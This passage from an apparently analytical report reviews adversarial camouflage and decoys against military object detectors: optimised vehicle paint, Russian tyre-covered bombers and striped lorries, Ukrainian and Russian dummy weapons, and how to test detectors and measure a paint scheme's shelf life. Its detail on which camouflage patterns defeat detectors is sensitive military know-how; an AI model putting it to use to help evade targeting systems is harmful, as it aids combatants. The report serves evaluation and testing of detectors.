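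The stronger version made four detectors miss between 3.2% and 6.8% of the vehicles they had otherwise found. The ordinary decal made them miss between 1.1% and 4.9%, so optimisation added at most 2.6 percentage points. Results varied far more among models that label every pixel instead of drawing boxes, and for one of them the printable pattern added 60 points. On a box lorry, even a plain grey square usually helped such a model trace the vehicle, because the bare roof had few features for it to use. Tests should therefore allow for the possibility that paint makes a target easier to find.

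Shrestha and colleagues also printed decals to scale, put them on die-cast vehicles and photographed each vehicle with and without its decal, but the decals never worked. They put the upper limit on the true success rate at 13.3%, which at the usual 95% confidence corresponds to about 21 trials without a success. Simulation had predicted a rate of 12.1%, which is below that limit, so the test was too small to show that printing had weakened the decals.

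In another experiment, they computed a separate pattern for each of 24 views, with no limit on colours. Every pattern succeeded, erasing on average 47% of the vehicle pixels it did not cover. A single pattern computed for all vehicles succeeded in 58% of the views and erased 6.5% of the uncovered pixels. An adversary can't repaint a lorry for each photograph, so in digital tests generally, only a single pattern resembles a real threat.

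Camouflage over the whole vehicle gives an attacker more surface to use. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026) reports success rates of 66% to 73% against three groups of models in tests on a 1:18 scale vehicle covered in printed film. The rates were higher in the simulator, and the paper attributes the drop mainly to differences between the simulated and real scenes.

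### How far one pattern carries across range, type and sensor

In a later TNO test on military vehicles, van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf computed a faint overlay for the whole camera frame that changes no pixel by more than 8 brightness steps out of 255 (*Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type*, 2024). A crew could not paint this overlay on a vehicle; an attacker would need access to the camera or its data stream to add it.

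The films came from a public database of seven military and two civilian vehicles driving in a circle 100 m across, at ranges from 1,000 to 4,500 m. Van Lier and colleagues trained a YOLOv3 detector for each combination of sensor and time of day, then used part of the data to compute each overlay and the rest to test it.

| What changed | Overlay computed on | Overlay tested on | Mean fall in mAP |
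|---|---|---|---|
| **Range (infrared, day)** | 1,500 m | Seven other ranges | 89% |
| **Vehicle type (infrared, day)** | BMP-2 and an SUV | Seven other vehicles | 97% |
| **Vehicle type (infrared, night)** | BMP-2 and an SUV | Seven other vehicles | 87% |
| **Vehicle type (visible light)** | BMP-2 and an SUV | Seven other vehicles | 75% |
| **Sensor or time of day** | One combination | Another combination | 2% to 42% |

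Random noise of the same strength lowered mAP by less than 1% in the range test, so the pattern clearly mattered. The abstract gives a median fall of more than 95% for that test, but the median of the seven published figures is 90%. The 100% fall at 4,500 m, the longest range, also means little because the detector's mAP there was only 0.10 without the overlay.

The range result does not apply to paint, because the overlay has the same size and sharpness in the frame at any distance, while a painted pattern appears smaller and loses detail as the vehicle gets farther away. The result for vehicle type is more relevant, since it shows that a pattern need not be computed separately for every vehicle in a fleet, at least when it covers the entire picture.

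Van Lier and colleagues also describe the attack as insensitive to orientation and position, but they did not vary either separately. Each vehicle drove in circles, so the overlay had already been computed on views from every side. To test orientation, the tester could compute the pattern on some headings and score it on others. A grid of views makes gaps visible. For example, the simulated trials in *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) covered eight elevation angles and every second degree of heading, or 1,440 views. To test position, the tester can shift the frame so that the same vehicle appears at the centre, sides and corners.

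### Camouflage that copies the scene

*In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (Fang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses an image-generating model to repaint vehicles in existing photographs. One version copies the ground immediately around the vehicle. A moving vehicle would need repainting at every stop, so another version copies something typical of the setting, such as fields for farmland or trees for a car park.

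The model first learned to transfer colour and texture to the vehicle while preserving the pattern of light and dark that shows its shape. In a second stage, it also learned to make a known detector classify the vehicle as background. The table shows average precision on aerial pictures from New Zealand, averaged over both versions. ViTDet is a transformer detector.

| Detector tested | Unaltered | Paint computed on Faster R-CNN | Paint computed on ViTDet |
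|---|---|---|---|
| **Faster R-CNN** | 98.3 | 22.9 | 11.4 |
| **ViTDet** | 97.8 | 33.7 | 12.4 |
| **YOLOv5** | 97.4 | 32.3 | 38.6 |
| **YOLOv8** | 95.4 | 19.3 | 25.2 |

On the aerial pictures, Faster R-CNN did worse against paint computed on ViTDet than against paint computed on Faster R-CNN itself. On everyday photographs the order was the usual one, and Faster R-CNN scored 38.5 against the ViTDet paint and 15.8 against its own. The strong transfer on the aerial pictures would be expected if much of the effect came from blending in, which makes a vehicle harder for any detector to find. It could also come from optimised patterns that happen to transfer well.

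Paint from the first stage would help separate these explanations, because it copies the scene without using a detector, but the main results don't include a score for it. A tester should compare the same vehicle in its ordinary colours, in scene-matched paint, and in scene-matched paint optimised against a detector. The difference between the last two would show what optimisation adds.

The experiment probably overstates the effect of a real paint scheme, for two reasons. Each of the 728 aerial test pictures had its own paint job, seen from one angle, whereas a real lorry's single paint job is seen from many. The pictures also cover only about 14 by 14 m of ground, so they do not show how the detector would perform on a wide scene.

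For the physical test, Fang and colleagues projected the camouflage onto 3D-printed models fixed to a white board and photographed them with a phone. They reported a clear drop in the recognizer's confidence. Projected light can be recomputed for each photograph and has no gloss, dirt or wear, so this is much weaker evidence than a trial with painted vehicles would be.

### Military colours, tested on clothing

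Two other designs from 2026 use the colours of ordinary camouflage, but the experimenters tested them on people. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) describes angular patches of colour like those of splinter camouflage. A program scatters 256 points over a sheet and gives each point a colour from a fixed military palette. Every spot on the sheet takes the colour of its nearest point. To attack a detector, the program moves the points without changing their colours.

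Each optimised pattern was compared with one of the same kind and palette whose points were left at random, which is an unusually good control. When the patterns covered the clothes of computer-generated people, YOLOv10's average precision was 0.59 to 0.70 with the random patterns and 0.26 to 0.29 with the optimised ones. The two looked alike to a human observer, so unfamiliar colours or shapes can't explain the difference. Across YOLO versions 9 to 12, optimisation lowered average precision by a mean of about 0.37. However, nobody printed the patterns, and when they were pasted over people in ordinary photographs, optimisation lowered average precision by no more than 0.06.

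In *VFACamou*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) designed clothing to hide its wearer from drones. Their program renders a three-dimensional person from many directions and at several sizes, estimates the lighting from the background, and shifts the pattern towards military colours. Patterns computed using Faster R-CNN made that detector miss the person in 93% of digital tests. Against the seven other detectors, the rate ranged from 40% for YOLOv3 to 96% for FCOS. Without training at several sizes, the rate on Faster R-CNN fell to 59%.

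Yan and colleagues then printed the pattern on a shirt and trousers and filmed the wearer outdoors from a drone. They plot success rates for five detectors and describe the effect as strong. They count every frame in which the detector missed the person as a success, including any frames it would have missed if the person wore ordinary clothes. Repeating the flight with the wearer in plain clothes, and again in an unoptimised pattern, would show how many of the misses the design caused. The simulated views ranged from 2° to 18° above the horizontal, so the digital results do not cover a drone looking straight down.

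Neither design shows that a painted vehicle would escape detection. A pattern is easier to keep intact on a rigid vehicle than on clothing, but a vehicle also has wheels, windows and a hard outline.

### Tyres on Russian bombers

Satellite pictures from 2023 show that Russia put tyres on parked bombers. One from 28 August shows a Tu-95 at the Engels-2 air base with tyres on its wings and the top of its fuselage. Others show Tu-160s covered in the same way. The pictures do not show why the crews did this or whether it protected the aircraft.

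The usual explanation is that the tyres confuse missiles that compare sensor images with stored ones. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* presents a remark by Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, as confirmation. At a think tank in September 2024, Moore called tyres on wings a "classic unclassified example" and said "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane".

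Moore was explaining why military users need to be able to label new pictures and retrain models themselves. Moore named no model, set of pictures or error rate, so the remark is an illustration that testers can't use as a measurement, though it may reflect tests that remain secret.

It also doesn't show how a missile would respond. The War Zone notes that the Ukrainian Neptune missile reportedly uses an infrared seeker, and that the Storm Shadow also homes in on infrared images. Tyres affect such a seeker through their temperature, not their appearance in a colour photograph. A system that matches images against a stored picture also works differently from a trained detector, so each needs its own test.

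For a detector that works on overhead pictures, the tester photographs the same type of aircraft bare, with tyres on it, and with plain sheets covering the same area. If the sheets reduce detection as much as the tyres do, the cause is probably the hidden surface and broken outline. If the tyres reduce it more, their appearance matters as well. Placing the tyres on the ground beside the aircraft shows whether the detector reacts to tyres anywhere nearby. The pictures must also be no sharper than those from the real sensor. At 30 cm per pixel, a tyre a metre across is only about three pixels wide.

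### Striped lorries in 2026

Around the end of May 2026, pictures of Russian military lorries with bold white markings appeared online. Newdick (2026), in *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, identified Ural and KamAZ lorries with at least two patterns, one of fairly straight zebra stripes and one of leaf-like swirls. The paint covered most outside surfaces, including the wheels. The name "dazzle" comes from First World War warship paint that made a ship's course and speed harder to judge.

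Ukraine was then attacking Russian supply lorries up to 200 km behind the front. According to RFE/RL, a US-funded broadcaster, the drones included the American-made Hornet, which reportedly costs about $6,000. Its operator reportedly chooses an object, which software may have flagged, and the drone flies into it. Some experts told the broadcaster that the Hornet could find and strike targets on its own, but a spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian defence innovation body, said a human always authorises strikes.

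The stripes could therefore matter most during the search, when software selects what to show the operator. A person who looks at the picture will easily recognise the lorry. Newdick adds that infrared cameras may be unaffected, and that Ukraine could train drones to look for the stripes because nothing else on the battlefield looks like them.

No published figures show whether the stripes work, and opinions differ. In UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s “Zebra” Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says* (2026), Major Mykola Kolesnyk, who commands a Ukrainian drone regiment, says the paint will not prevent strikes at all. A Russian military channel quoted in Charter 97's *The Russian Military Has Started Repainting Military Equipment "under Zebra Color* (2026) also doubts that the paint affects current drones. Geert De Cubber of Belgium's military academy told RFE/RL that patterns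 missing from a detector's training images would certainly affect it. According to a comment in *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026) from RUSI, a British defence think tank, the outcome depends on the sensors, the algorithms and any use of thermal cameras.

Kolesnyk and De Cubber could both be right. A drone operator can spot a striped lorry without help from software and destroy it, so such a strike is not evidence of how well the detector works. A count of destroyed striped lorries would not settle the question without a comparison with ordinary lorries on the same roads and a record of whether software or a person found each one.

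Arbitrary stripes also differ from a pattern optimised to fool a classifier. In *Investigating robustness of adversarial camouflage (AC) for naval vessels*, Løkken, Aurdal and colleagues (2020), most of them at Norway's defence research establishment, computed three patterns for pictures of frigates, two of them striped. One of the striped patterns made the classifier it was computed on mistake five of six frigates for civilian ships. A plain checkerboard in the same place fooled none of the classifiers. The striped patterns transferred poorly to other classifiers, and six pictures is a very small test, but the result gives no reason to expect arbitrary stripes to work like computed ones. Nothing published suggests that anyone computed the lorries' patterns, so if they work, it is more likely because they make the lorries look unfamiliar.

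Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, takes that view. He told RFE/RL that the paint pushes vehicles "out of distribution", but that any one scheme would work only briefly, because developers would retrain the model on thousands of pictures of striped vehicles and the Russians would then change the pattern, restarting the cycle. *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026), from Humphreys's UT Austin Radionavigation Lab, adds that remote operators still fly the drones, though it expects such tactics to spread as AI does more of the work.

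The cycle is plausible, but the photographs do not yet show it. RFE/RL suggests that the swirls may have come after the zebra stripes. But Newdick had already described both patterns on 1 June, within days of the first pictures, so the swirls need not be a response to retraining.

### Measuring the shelf life of a paint scheme

The shelf life of a scheme runs from its first use until the detector in service has regained most of its lost performance. A tester can measure how many pictures the detector needs to recover, how long it takes to obtain and use them, and whether the recovery lasts when the pattern changes.

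To measure the number of pictures, the tester first records how often the detector finds ordinary lorries and striped lorries at its working threshold. Developers then retrain copies of the detector with increasing numbers of striped pictures, for example 30, 100, 300, 1,000 and 3,000. After each run, the share of the loss recovered is

R(n) = [d(n) − d(0)] / [d₀ − d(0)]

Here d(n) is the detection rate for striped lorries after retraining on n pictures of them, d(0) is the rate for striped lorries before retraining, and d₀ is the original rate for ordinary lorries. Suppose the detector finds 90% of ordinary lorries and 50% of striped ones, and retraining on 300 pictures raises the rate for striped lorries to 82%. The recovery is then 0.32/0.40, or 80%. By the formula given earlier for decoys, distinguishing 82% from 90% takes about 290 independent images of each kind of lorry.

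The test lorries and roads must differ from those used in retraining, or the detector may have memorised them. Each run also needs a control in which developers add the same number of pictures of ordinary lorries, since further training may help by itself. Another control should use lorries with an unrelated alteration, because even plain black bars recovered part of the loss in Stein and colleagues' test.

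Humphreys's "thousands of images" is an estimate, and not all of the images need to be photographs, because Stein and colleagues' detector also learned from computer-generated camouflage. Fang and colleagues' system takes 7 to 8 seconds to repaint a vehicle in a picture, so a tool of similar speed could make 3,000 pictures of striped lorries in under seven hours, and the original boxes marking the vehicles would still be correct. The tester should still measure recovery on photographs of real painted vehicles. Stripes may also be easier for a detector to learn than nets and foliage, because they hide less of the vehicle.

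The full delay L includes noticing the new paint, collecting and labelling pictures, retraining the detector, checking the result and installing the updated detector on the drones. Noticing may take longest, because a detector does not report the striped lorries it misses, so someone has to find them by other means. To measure L, the organisers of an exercise can add an unannounced paint scheme to the test images and record how many days pass before a corrected detector is in use.

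If the adversary changes its paint every T days and the response takes L days, the detector faces a scheme it has not learned for a fraction L/T of the time, capped at 1. With a 12-day response and a new scheme every 30 days, the fraction is 40%. If the response takes longer than 30 days, the detector always faces a scheme it has not learned. Moore described a hypothetical case of this, in which the adversary defeats a six-month retraining effort the next day by replacing the tyres with something else.

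The calculation assumes that each new scheme gives the adversary a fresh period of protection. The tester can check this by retraining the model on zebra stripes and testing it on swirls, then doing the reverse. If learning one pattern restores detection of the other, the adversary gains little by switching between them. The tester should repeat this with several patterns, always keeping at least one out of training, and should also check that the retrained model still detects ordinary lorries as well as before and does not label striped barriers or road markings as lorries.

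Optimised patterns need a different check, because retraining changes the model that the adversary computed them against. A pattern may stop working after any update, even if the new training data includes no painted vehicles, and a new pattern computed on the updated model may work just as well as the old one did. The tester should therefore score both the old pattern and a fresh one after each update. Colours are also harder to change in an optimised pattern than in hand-painted stripes, which a crew can repaint in an afternoon. When the Voronoi patterns were repainted in another military palette, they did no better than random ones, so each new palette would need a new computation.

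## What the use of decoys in Ukraine shows

Russia and Ukraine both use dummy weapons, and soldiers, manufacturers and journalists have described many of them. Unlike the published experiments, their reports cover real decoys used against a real enemy. But none was written to evaluate a detector, and most omit the information a tester would most want.

### Four questions for each report

A tester can grade any report of a decoy by asking four questions.

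1. Did anyone place the decoy in the field? A catalogue shows only that someone sells it.
2. Did the enemy strike it?
3. Did a machine help to recognize it as a target?
4. Did the setting affect the result?

An answer can be shown (with pictures or records that others can check), claimed (someone asserts it as fact), guessed or unreported. A decoy's stated purpose doesn't answer any of the questions, because software may never have processed an image of a decoy meant to fool it.

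The second and third questions are independent. A person can order a strike on a decoy without help from software, and a detector can flag a decoy that its operator then ignores. Good evidence on the fourth question would be the same decoy succeeding in one kind of place and failing in another. An operator's account of why a target looked convincing would be weaker evidence, but still useful.

### Wooden rocket launchers in 2022

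The best-known Ukrainian case involves wooden copies of HIMARS, an American rocket launcher mounted on a lorry. The first-hand account comes from a senior Ukrainian official who spoke anonymously to The Washington Post. According to Ukrinform's *Ukrainian forces using dummy HIMARS to lure Russian missiles*, which relays the account, Russian drones detected the copies and sent their locations to ships in the Black Sea. The official said the copies drew at least 10 Kalibr cruise missiles within a few weeks. The Kyiv Independent (2022) adds that this success led Ukraine to make more.

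One unnamed person, on the side that gained from the story, is therefore the source for both the placement of the decoys and the strikes on them. The figure is the number of missiles fired. We can't calculate a success rate from it without knowing how many decoys were in the field and how many times a Russian drone flew over one and nothing happened.

Militarnyi's *Ukrainian servicemen are using HIMARS mockups as decoys* also quotes the official as saying that a battery is like a "VIP target" when drones detect it. The detection may not have been automatic, since a person watching the video could have spotted the launcher and passed on its position. The relayed accounts don't mention software or describe where the decoys stood.

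### Metal howitzers and inflatable tanks

Metinvest, a Ukrainian steel company, makes copies of howitzers, mortars and radars from scrap, plastic pipe and plywood. In 2023 a company spokesman told CNN that Russian forces had destroyed "many hundreds" of them (Bell, Tarasova and Bairin, in *True to life but without the price tag*). He showed CNN photographs of decoys in the field and said the army returns the wreckage after each hit. Metinvest reproduces the report on its own site as *The aim is twofold* (2023), so it evidently stands by the claims.

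The numbers are hard to reconcile. Euromaidan Press (2023) reported in August that Metinvest had delivered just over 250 decoys. The Jerusalem Post, relaying a Wall Street Journal report from around the same time, says Russian forces had destroyed roughly half of the company's decoys. That would be about 125, well short of many hundreds. Deliveries may have risen quickly, or the company may have changed how it counted. The spokesman told CNN that Metinvest counts the decoys destroyed, not those produced, so its count alone can't be used to calculate the share destroyed.

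Russia has reported destroying more Ukrainian weapons than Ukraine possesses, which the Jerusalem Post presents as further evidence that the decoys work. Strikes on decoys could explain the excess, but so could exaggeration or two units claiming the same gun.

If a decoy design survives too long in the field, Metinvest's designers change it. This crude testing may well have improved the decoys, but a decoy can survive even if it is convincing, because no drone flew near it or because the Russians had better targets. An enterprise chief told The Irish Times (2023) that the decoys had to convince Russian forces watching through drones. These accounts don't indicate whether the people watching had help from software, and none compares decoys in different settings.

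Even less is documented about inflatable decoys. Inflatech, a Czech company, makes inflatable tanks for Ukraine. The Jerusalem Post reports that four fit in a civilian vehicle and that they inflate in ten minutes, but it doesn't report a strike on one. More recently, *From inflatable Chinese jets to fake F-16s* (Udinmwen, 2026) mentioned a Russian strike that destroyed a fake Ukrainian F-16. If the mention is accurate, it answers the first two questions but not the other two.

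### Why a struck decoy may have fooled nobody

A destroyed decoy may not have deceived anyone, although Metinvest assumes it has. *Без права на ошибку* (2026), an article in the Russian state newspaper Российская газета, describes a Russian drone unit near the Dnieper that identifies Ukrainian dummies and strikes them anyway. The unit leaves them until it has dealt with urgent targets, then uses them as practice for new recruits. A recruit typically searches for Ukrainian soldiers by drone, and hits a dummy if none appear and the battery is running low. The unit mostly uses captured drones for this.

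The newspaper has an obvious interest in portraying Russian operators as hard to fool, and one unit's habits may not be typical. But the account is specific and plausible, and it means that a decoy's wreckage isn't enough to show that it worked. A tester would also need to know whether the operator thought the decoy was real at the time of the strike.

The article also says that signs build up around a real position, however well it is hidden. These include footpaths, a generator's heat, the glint of a tablet screen at night and drones taking off. Operators strike when several of these signs point to one spot, and a dummy of plywood and canvas lacks them. In this account, the immediate surroundings help operators avoid being deceived rather than making them easier to deceive.

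Context might protect a detector in the same way if its training images included those signs. A drone taking off is hard to recognize in a single image, but footpaths are easier, and a tester could check whether removing footpaths from pictures of real positions lowers the detector's score.

### A real gun that seemed to be burning

In November 2026 a Ukrainian soldier described protecting a real M777 howitzer by changing what was around it. According to Ukrinform's *Військовий розповів, як вдалося хитрощами врятувати гармату М777 від російських FPV-дронів* (2026), soldiers lit a small fire to make the howitzer appear to be in flames, and the Russian first-person-view (FPV) drones targeting it turned away. Pilots normally steer FPV drones by watching video from the drone's camera.

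The setting matters in this story, since the gun did not change. But the evidence for this is the crew's account, and the pilots may have turned away for another reason, such as a low battery or a better target.

If the fire did work, it probably convinced the pilots that the howitzer they saw was already destroyed. A detector run on the same video could have correctly boxed the howitzer with a high confidence score, so a test that counts only missed detections would record no failure. Testing for this kind of deception requires a separate check of whether the system, or the person using it, can tell working equipment from wrecks.

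### Aircraft painted on airfields

RFE/RL's *Zebra Trucks* says that Russia has painted outlines of aircraft and submarines on its bases to lure missiles onto empty concrete. RFE/RL gives no source for this claim and reports no strike on a painting. The article describes what the paintings are for, but doesn't establish that any missile with image recognition ever flew at one.

The paintings would nonetheless be a good way to test whether a detector relies on context. A painted aircraft has a plausible outline and sits where a real aircraft would, but it has no height, engine heat or real shadow. If a detector flagged one on an apron but not the same outline painted on a car park, the setting would probably be the reason. If it flagged both, the outline alone would be enough to fool it. The tyres that Russian crews laid on parked bombers have the opposite purpose, since they alter real aircraft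 instead of imitating them.

### Chinese-made inflatables

In November 2026 The Telegraph reported that Chinese companies were selling inflatable aircraft, tanks and missile launchers through online marketplaces, some of the aircraft for as little as a few hundred dollars. Militarnyi's *Russia Uses Chinese Inflatable Mock-Ups of Military Equipment to Distract Ukrainian Strikes* (2026) summarises the investigation. One manufacturer, Gauss, advertises models that imitate the appearance, heat and radio signals of real equipment. A tester would want to compare thermal images of the product and the real vehicle before relying on that claim.

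The import figures are also weaker evidence than they look. The Telegraph found that Russia had imported at least 10 billion roubles' worth of Chinese goods since the full-scale invasion under a customs code that makers of military inflatables use. The same code covers sports and tourism equipment, so an unknown share of the money went on civilian goods. Three days later, *Russische Attrappen im Ukraine-Krieg* (Brüggmann, 2026) reported that Russia had imported about €110 million of imitation aircraft, tanks and launchers, and cited the customs code as the sign that they were plastic. The two sums match at about 91 roubles to the euro, so the later report probably counted all the goods imported under the code as decoys.

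The Telegraph also says that earlier evidence had confirmed Russia's use of at least some Chinese decoys. This supports the claim that Russia has deployed them, but Militarnyi's summary describes no strike on one, no software that mistook one for real equipment, and no position where one stood. Two analysts explain why an army would want decoys. Robert Tollast of RUSI points out that they are far simpler to make than real equipment, and Michael Kofman of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, says their role has grown because constant drone surveillance makes large equipment so hard to hide.

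The Gauss catalogue also includes inflatable hangars and camouflage shelters that give off heat, which suggest a hidden vehicle without showing one. Because no vehicle is visible for a vehicle detector to find, these decoys could deceive only an analyst or software that treats a warm shelter as a target in itself.

### Mannequins beside the road

The Russian decoys that observers most often link to machine vision appeared on 8 November 2026. Pictures showed broken-down cars parked beside roads in occupied territory, with uniformed mannequins and machine guns pointing at the sky. The decoys imitated mobile fire teams, the small crews that shoot at drones from the roadside.

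DonPress' *Z-канал показал, как армия рф пытается обмануть украинские дроны* (2026) traces the pictures to the Russian military channel Военный осведомитель, whose caption says only that the mock-ups distract Ukrainian kamikaze drones. The idea that they target artificial intelligence comes from Ukrainian sources. Militarnyi's *Russia Uses Mannequins to Set Up Decoy Mobile Fire Team Positions* (2026) quotes analysts at the Exilenova+ channel, who call the mannequins "likely an attempt to counter AI-powered drones". DonPress writes that the Russians are probably trying to fool drones trained to recognize the silhouettes of fire teams.

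The guess is reasonable, because a crude mannequin might fool a detector more easily than a person. But DonPress suggests two other motives. Russia may lack the soldiers to guard its roads, or local commanders may be sending the photographs to their superiors as false proof that the roads are defended.

The photographs show that someone built the positions, but neither article reports a strike on one. The scene is more complete than a lone dummy, with a vehicle, a weapon and a roadside that fit together, which makes it a good candidate for testing a detector. A tester could photograph the mannequins with the car and gun, then without them, then in an empty field, and see which change lowers the detector's score most.

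### A dummy launcher left in view

On 2 December 2026, Defense Express' *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance (Video)* reported that Ukraine's 42nd Brigade had found a dummy of the Kozerog, a mobile Russian launcher, and published footage of it. According to the brigade's spokesman, Oleksii Falin, Russian troops leave the dummy visible near real equipment that they have hidden much better. When the real weapon fires, Ukrainian drone operators search the area for it and may find the dummy first.

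This use of setting resembles the example of the dug-in position and the car park. Incoming fire raises the odds that a launcher is nearby, so an operator needs less evidence from an object's appearance to accept it as one. This expectation depends on where and when the operator is looking, and may have nothing to do with the ground in the picture. A detector that processes only the image can't take the firing into account unless its operators lower the confidence threshold during such a search. If they do, the tester should run the decoy test at the lower threshold too.

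Falin also described a damaged Russian tank that troops had disguised as the one that fired, while the working tank sat in a better-hidden shelter nearby. As with the burning howitzer, the deception was about the decoy's condition, and a detector that labelled it "tank" would be correct.

The 42nd Brigade evidently recognized the Kozerog as a dummy, which is why it published the video. More generally, soldiers can expose only the decoys they recognize, while the makers and users of decoys prefer to describe the ones that drew fire. Combining their reports therefore doesn't give a success rate for either side.

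The table grades each case. "Purpose only" means that someone has described what the decoy was for without reporting that it had that effect.

| Case | Placed | Struck | Machine helped recognize it | Setting mattered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Wooden HIMARS** | Claimed | Claimed | Unreported | Unreported |
| **Metinvest mock-ups** | Shown | Claimed | Unreported | Unreported |
| **Inflatech tanks** | Unreported | Unreported | Unreported | Unreported |
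| **Fake F-16** | Claimed | Claimed | Unreported | Unreported |
| **Dummies near the Dnieper** | Claimed | Claimed, knowingly | Unreported | Claimed |
| **Real M777 beside a fire** | Claimed | Claimed to have escaped | Unreported | Claimed |
| **Painted aircraft** | Claimed | Unreported | Purpose only | Unreported |
| **Chinese inflatables** | Claimed | Unreported | Unreported | Unreported |
| **Roadside mannequins** | Shown | Unreported | Purpose only, guessed | Unreported |
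| **Dummy Kozerog** | Shown | Unreported | Unreported | Purpose only |
| **Disguised wreck of a tank** | Claimed | Unreported | Unreported | Claimed |

### Whether a model or an operator chose the target

None of the strikes in these cases can be attributed to recognition software. The reports of Russian strikes mention reconnaissance drones, cruise missiles and Lancet attack drones, but not whether such software helped select a target. It may have helped in some strikes without being reported.

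More is public about Ukraine's drones, although the accounts conflict. The Exilenova+ analysts describe drones that find and attack targets on their own. Brave1's spokesman insists that a human authorises every strike, and also told RFE/RL that AI "may help at certain parts of the process". Both descriptions could fit a drone like the Hornet, because its final approach would look fully autonomous from the ground even though an operator had picked the target.

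In such a system, software and a person may both contribute to a strike on a decoy. Software may draw attention to the decoy, a person may accept it as a target, and software may then keep the drone pointed at it. This last step, tracking, doesn't require judging whether the object is real. The strike would count as an error by the recognizer only if the recognizer had flagged the object and the flag had influenced the person's choice.

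To establish that, an investigator would need the saved video, the detector's bounding boxes and confidence scores, and the time at which the operator selected the target. Even then, the operator might have chosen the same decoy without the software. An exercise could measure the software's effect by hiding its flags in a random half of the flights. If operators attacked 30% of the decoys with flags showing and 20% without, the flags would have raised the attack rate by 10 percentage points.

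Brave1's spokesman also said that Russia keeps testing new camouflage and Ukraine keeps adapting, but he had "no comment on the specifics", so there is no error rate to examine. If a developer claims that its software rejects decoys, the buyer should ask how many real targets it also rejects. The first network in Tang and colleagues' radar experiment almost never classified a false target as real, but it classified 21% of the real targets as false.

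### Maurin's case for deceiving the whole chain

Maurin (2026), in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, argues that armies should design deception for machines as well as commanders. Sensors now watch the battlefield so closely that hiding no longer protects moving troops, so troops also need to present a false picture as they move. Because the enemy forms its picture partly through automated sensing and classification, deception should target that whole chain and the speed at which it produces decisions. Units from section to corps should coordinate their deception.

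Maurin's main example deceived people listening to a radio and involved no classifier. In January 2025, at a command post in Pokrovsk, Maurin made a fake radio call claiming to be inside a trench that the Russians might already have taken. Two minutes later, a Ukrainian drone's thermal camera showed two soldiers coming out of a bunker to check, along with an unarmed third person. The call revealed who held the trench.

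Maurin acknowledges that "the effect on automated classifiers is my proposal, not an observed result" and that not every targeting chain is automated. The article also discloses that Maurin started Fog Defence, a company that develops decoys imitating tactical signatures. The company gains if armies accept the argument, which is a reason to want independent tests but doesn't make the reasoning wrong.

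Some of the article's evidence concerns Russia's unarmed decoy drones, which imitate a radar return rather than a visual scene, so it has little bearing on image recognizers. Maurin's more relevant prediction is that a new decoy may fool a system at first, but a system trained on confirmed examples will learn to recognize it. The same would be true of a paint scheme. Metinvest redesigns decoys that survive too long, which suggests that its designers expect human observers to learn in a similar way.

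Maurin also proposes that a rejected decoy can still be useful, because rejecting it uses analysts' attention or the classifier's capacity. The point about attention is plausible, since someone has to look at each doubtful object. The point about capacity is weaker for a detector like YOLO, which does nearly the same amount of computing for an image with one vehicle as for an image with twenty. A tester can measure the burden on analysts by adding decoys to an exercise and recording how much longer the analysts take to confirm the real targets.

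Without that kind of measurement, no result could count against the claim, because a decoy would count as a success whether it fooled the system or the system rejected it. Maurin does call both outcomes hypotheses, and suggests judging deception by two measurable criteria: whether the enemy spends more on engaging a decoy than the deceiver spent on it, and whether the deception gives the deceiver freedom of action.

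### What a decoy costs and what it wastes

The first of Maurin's measures is easy to calculate roughly. Suppose a decoy costs C, the enemy strikes it with probability p, and the munition costs M. On average the enemy wastes p × M, so the exchange favours the decoy's owner when

p × M > C

Metinvest's copy of the M777 costs just under $1,000, according to CNN, and the Wall Street Journal's figure of roughly half gives a p of about 0.5. The decoy therefore breaks even against a munition that costs about $2,000. A $6,000 drone, the reported price of a Hornet, would give an expected waste of $3,000, or three times the cost of the decoy. (Ukraine flies the US-made Hornet, so this only illustrates the price range.) With a $500 drone, the expected waste would be only $250, and the decoy's owner would lose money. A captured drone, like those the Russian unit used for practice, costs its new owner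 nothing to buy.

A Chinese inflatable decoy priced at "a few hundred dollars" might cost $500. At that price, the decoys would cost less than the $6,000 Hornets used on them if Ukraine struck more than one in twelve. There is no public figure for the share actually struck, and no report of a Hornet hitting one.

These inputs are uncertain. The Jerusalem Post says a copy of the M777 takes about two weeks to build, so a price under $1,000 probably leaves out much of the labour. The one-half figure covers all of Metinvest's decoys up to one date, and some of the survivors may have drawn fire later. A single decoy can also attract several munitions, in which case p should be the average number fired at each decoy.

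The calculation also leaves out transport, the danger to the crew that sets up the decoy, and the risk that a strike on the decoy hits something real nearby. It omits benefits too, namely the reconnaissance time the enemy wastes and the real weapons that survive. A real M777 costs several million dollars. If a $1,000 decoy reduced the chance of losing a $3 million gun by just one percentage point, it would save $30,000 on average, ten times the expected waste of $3,000 in the first example. But a wasted munition saves a gun only if it would otherwise have hit one, and an enemy with plenty of drones can send another.

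For someone testing a recognizer, the most important omission is a breakdown of p, the share of decoys destroyed. Where software screens the images and a person approves each strike, p is roughly the product of the probabilities that a drone photographs the decoy, that the detector reports it, and that the operator accepts the report. If each is 0.8, p is 0.51, close to Metinvest's one half. But p would be almost the same if drones photographed only 55% of the decoys, the detector reported every one they photographed, and the operator accepted 93% of the reports. A tester therefore can't calculate the detector's false detection rate from p alone.

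Improving the detector can still change the economics considerably. If developers cut the share of decoys that it reports from 0.8 to 0.2 and the other two probabilities stay at 0.8, the chance of a strike falls to 0.13. A $1,000 decoy then breaks even only against munitions that cost about $7,800 or more.

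## Countermeasures and what each one costs

Developers can always make a detector report fewer decoys by making it report fewer objects of every kind. Tests of a countermeasure therefore need to measure both how much deception it removes and how it affects detection of real targets in ordinary pictures. Published tests often include both measurements for patches, but hardly any include either for decoys.

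### Training a detector to rely less on context

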